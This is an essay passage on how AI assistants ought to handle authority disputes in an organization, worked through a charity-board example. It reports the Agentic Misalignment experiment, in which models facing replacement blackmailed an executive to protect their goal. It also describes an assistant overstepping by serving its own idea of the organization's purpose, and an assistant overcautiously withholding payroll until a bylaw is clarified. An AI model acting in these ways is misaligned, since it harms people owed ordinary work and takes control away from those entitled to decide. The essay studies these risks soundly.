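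An assistant that decides for itself what its organization's true purpose is, and serves that purpose whatever the leaders say, is accountable to nobody. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one experiment, the company had given the model a goal, and an executive who was changing the company's direction planned to replace the model that afternoon. The model also learned that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. The scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to protect their goal, and the models are now old. But the experiment shows what can go wrong when an assistant holds on to an earlier statement of a company's purpose against people entitled to change it.

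Appeals to the organization's real intentions are also hard to test. Großmann points out that nobody can observe intentions directly and that they are easy to reconstruct afterwards, so people can call almost any harmful result unintended. If the building's roof collapsed, everyone could say that the charity had never really wanted that. Großmann argues that people should assess AI against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable beforehand. For the charity, that target would be a written record of who may decide what.

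OpenAI takes a similar view of individuals. Its October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, even if the model is trying to help. The model may point out consequences a person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will choose as a choice she has made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same reasoning to larger goals. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that aim on their own.

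The warning applies even more strongly to a board with contradictory votes and no rule for resolving them, because the board has no settled preference to guess. A person who hesitates over an angry email may already have one that a good friend could guess.

An assistant can largely avoid both dangers by being loyal to the charity's procedures. It would carry out orders from people with authority over the matter, decline orders that exceed that authority, and refer the dispute to the next body up. Refusing usually leaves the decision with the charity, whereas paying, deleting or publishing something may take it away. But refusing can still cause harm, and an assistant that runs the payroll exercises a great deal of power if it refuses to pay anyone until the board has clarified a bylaw. It would be better to set a limit below which the assistant follows ordinary instructions and reports its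 doubts afterwards.

Procedures can also fail when the highest authority is itself breaking the law. A lawyer may then be able to disclose what she knows to outsiders, but Askell and colleagues ask Claude to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. They doubt that its judgment is good enough, and society has not yet developed ways of handling such reports. This precaution is reasonable while a forged memo could lead the assistant to make a false accusation, but it leaves some wrongdoing unreported. A charity can reduce this risk by naming an outside auditor in the assistant's instructions, so that reports to the auditor are authorized.

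The charity must then control who can change those instructions. If the director can edit them alone, he can delete the passage about the children's room, remove the auditor's address and give his order again. The assistant would still be following its instructions, but they would now be the director's. The board could prevent this by requiring its own approval for any change to the rules on authority and having the assistant's supplier notify all three members of each change.
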